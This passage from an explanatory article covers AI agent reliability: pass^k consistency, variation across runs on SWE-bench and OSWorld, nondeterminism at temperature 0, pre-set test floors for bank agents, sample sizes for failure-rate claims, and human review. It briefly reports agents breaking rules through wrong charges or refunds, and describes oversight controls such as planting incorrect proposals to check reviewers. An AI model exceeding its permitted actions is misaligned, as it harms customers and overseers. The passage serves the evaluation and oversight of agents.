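The other measures changed unevenly. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. They also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Most agents handled tool faults well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. *ReliabilityBench* found a similar weakness in agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests were reworded and included distracting details and corrections.

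Agents may have become more dependable even if their consistency has stayed flat, because the score gives no credit for success. An agent that fails a task every time has a consistency of 1 on it. If a newer model solves the task half the time, its consistency is 0, even though it is more useful and has a higher pass^k. Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the share of successes in five runs varies by chance around one half.

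### How identical runs diverge

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using two agent programs and two temperature settings. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup. A new method that scores two points higher in a single run may therefore be no better. With typical variation, a researcher would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

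The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems in a single run on average, but only 15.5% in all five runs (pass^5). If every problem had been equally hard for it, pass^5 would have been 0.5%. Devstral 2, in the other agent program, averaged 63.5% in a single run and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, compared with 10% if all problems had been equally hard. Both models fall between the erratic and steady agents, with Devstral 2 closer to the steady one.

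Lowering the temperature to 0 did not make the runs identical, because the scores used to choose each token can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one is chosen.

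Once two runs differ by one token, the model continues each from a different context. For DeepSWE-preview in one agent program, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 with ordinary sampling and at token 56 with temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the run.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split in Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The model had to add a method to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

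### Does less randomness make success repeatable?

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation between scores in any of these experiments, and it could lower the success rate. In the same agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using a set of tasks called OSWorld. A strong agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. The researchers also tested a stricter form of determinism on three smaller models, combining temperature 0 with software that performs the model's calculations the same way regardless of how many requests the server is handling.

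| Model | pass^3, ordinary sampling | pass^3, deterministic | Single-run success, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 29.3% |

Removing the randomness raised pass^3 for two models and lowered it for the third. If the deterministic runs had been identical, the last two columns would match. The remaining gap probably comes from the computer, where a window may open slightly later in one run than in another and change the screenshot. Cosmetic changes to the desktop alone reduced pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

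Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Some tasks allowed several reasonable interpretations, but the scoring program accepted only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. In a separate test, they left the instructions unchanged but allowed up to five retries, either telling the agent only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain the problem. These are the values of pass^3:

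| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The gains are probably larger than an ordinary user could achieve, because the clarifications and explanations drew on the scoring program. Average success also rose, so part of the improvement came from solving more tasks.

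Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then kept the clarified instructions and had a model compare earlier runs of each task and write a plan for later ones. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. The plans relied on correct labels of which earlier runs had succeeded, which a deployed agent might not have.

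### Minimum results fixed before testing

A company can set a bound by deciding before the test which results would rule an agent out. If it sets the bound after seeing the results, it can choose one that the agent happens to meet.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard document that states how much an agent does on its own, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The document also lists "floors", the minimum results that the bank sets before testing. If the agent misses a safety floor, the bank can't issue the document, however good the average result.

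One example is an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read records, draft a report and recommend a decision, which an analyst must approve. The floors require that it never try to close a case, file a report with a regulator or contact a customer, and never invent facts in a draft. It must also recognise more than a set share of requests outside its remit. The document expires after a month, or earlier if the bank materially changes the model, tools, controls or types of alert.

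The draft reports no trials, and Hsu and colleagues do not specify how many times a bank should repeat each test. The number matters because the bank can check a minimum requirement such as "no invented facts" only on the runs it tests, but it wants to know whether future runs will meet it too.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n runs without a failure would be 0.99^n. The bank needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

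$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07$$

The bank therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, it would need 2,995. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

The test is also hard for a good agent to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The bank can allow one failure if it plans for 473 runs from the start. It can't add runs after seeing a failure, or repeat the test until the agent passes, because extra chances make a lucky pass more likely.

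The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a shared fault affects many of them, 299 runs may provide much less evidence than they appear to.

The test tasks must also be a random sample of the work the agent will do. The steady agent, which always fails a fifth of tasks, would pass all 299 runs of a task it can solve, but would almost certainly fail at least once on 299 different tasks drawn at random. Even if an agent passed all 299 different tasks, this would only show that its average failure rate is low, and it could still fail every time on a rare type of request.

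Rabanser and colleagues explain why claims about failure rates are harder to make for agents than for traditional engineered systems. A failure rate requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, receive unanticipated requests, and work with websites and tools that change after the test. So a bank that updates the model can't count its earlier runs towards the 299.

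### Human checks in deployed agents

Many companies limit the damage from unreliable agents by having a person check the work often. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge. Teams often gave up some capability to keep an agent under control, and one kept older models running because newer ones could break its existing workflows.

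The data come from April to November 2025, and agents have improved since. The researchers also found many respondents through their own professional networks. Pan and colleagues therefore present the figures as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates for all agents.

The benefit of frequent checks depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that the agent never repairs. Without checks, the task goes wrong 63% of the time. If a reviewer checks each block of ten steps as it is finished and corrects 90% of the faulty blocks, the task goes wrong about 9% of the time. If the reviewer corrects only half of them, it goes wrong about 39% of the time.

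Hsu and colleagues propose measuring whether approval works. A bank would record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It would also occasionally plant incorrect proposals, which software would block from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If, according to the logs, reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the bank would have to class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.
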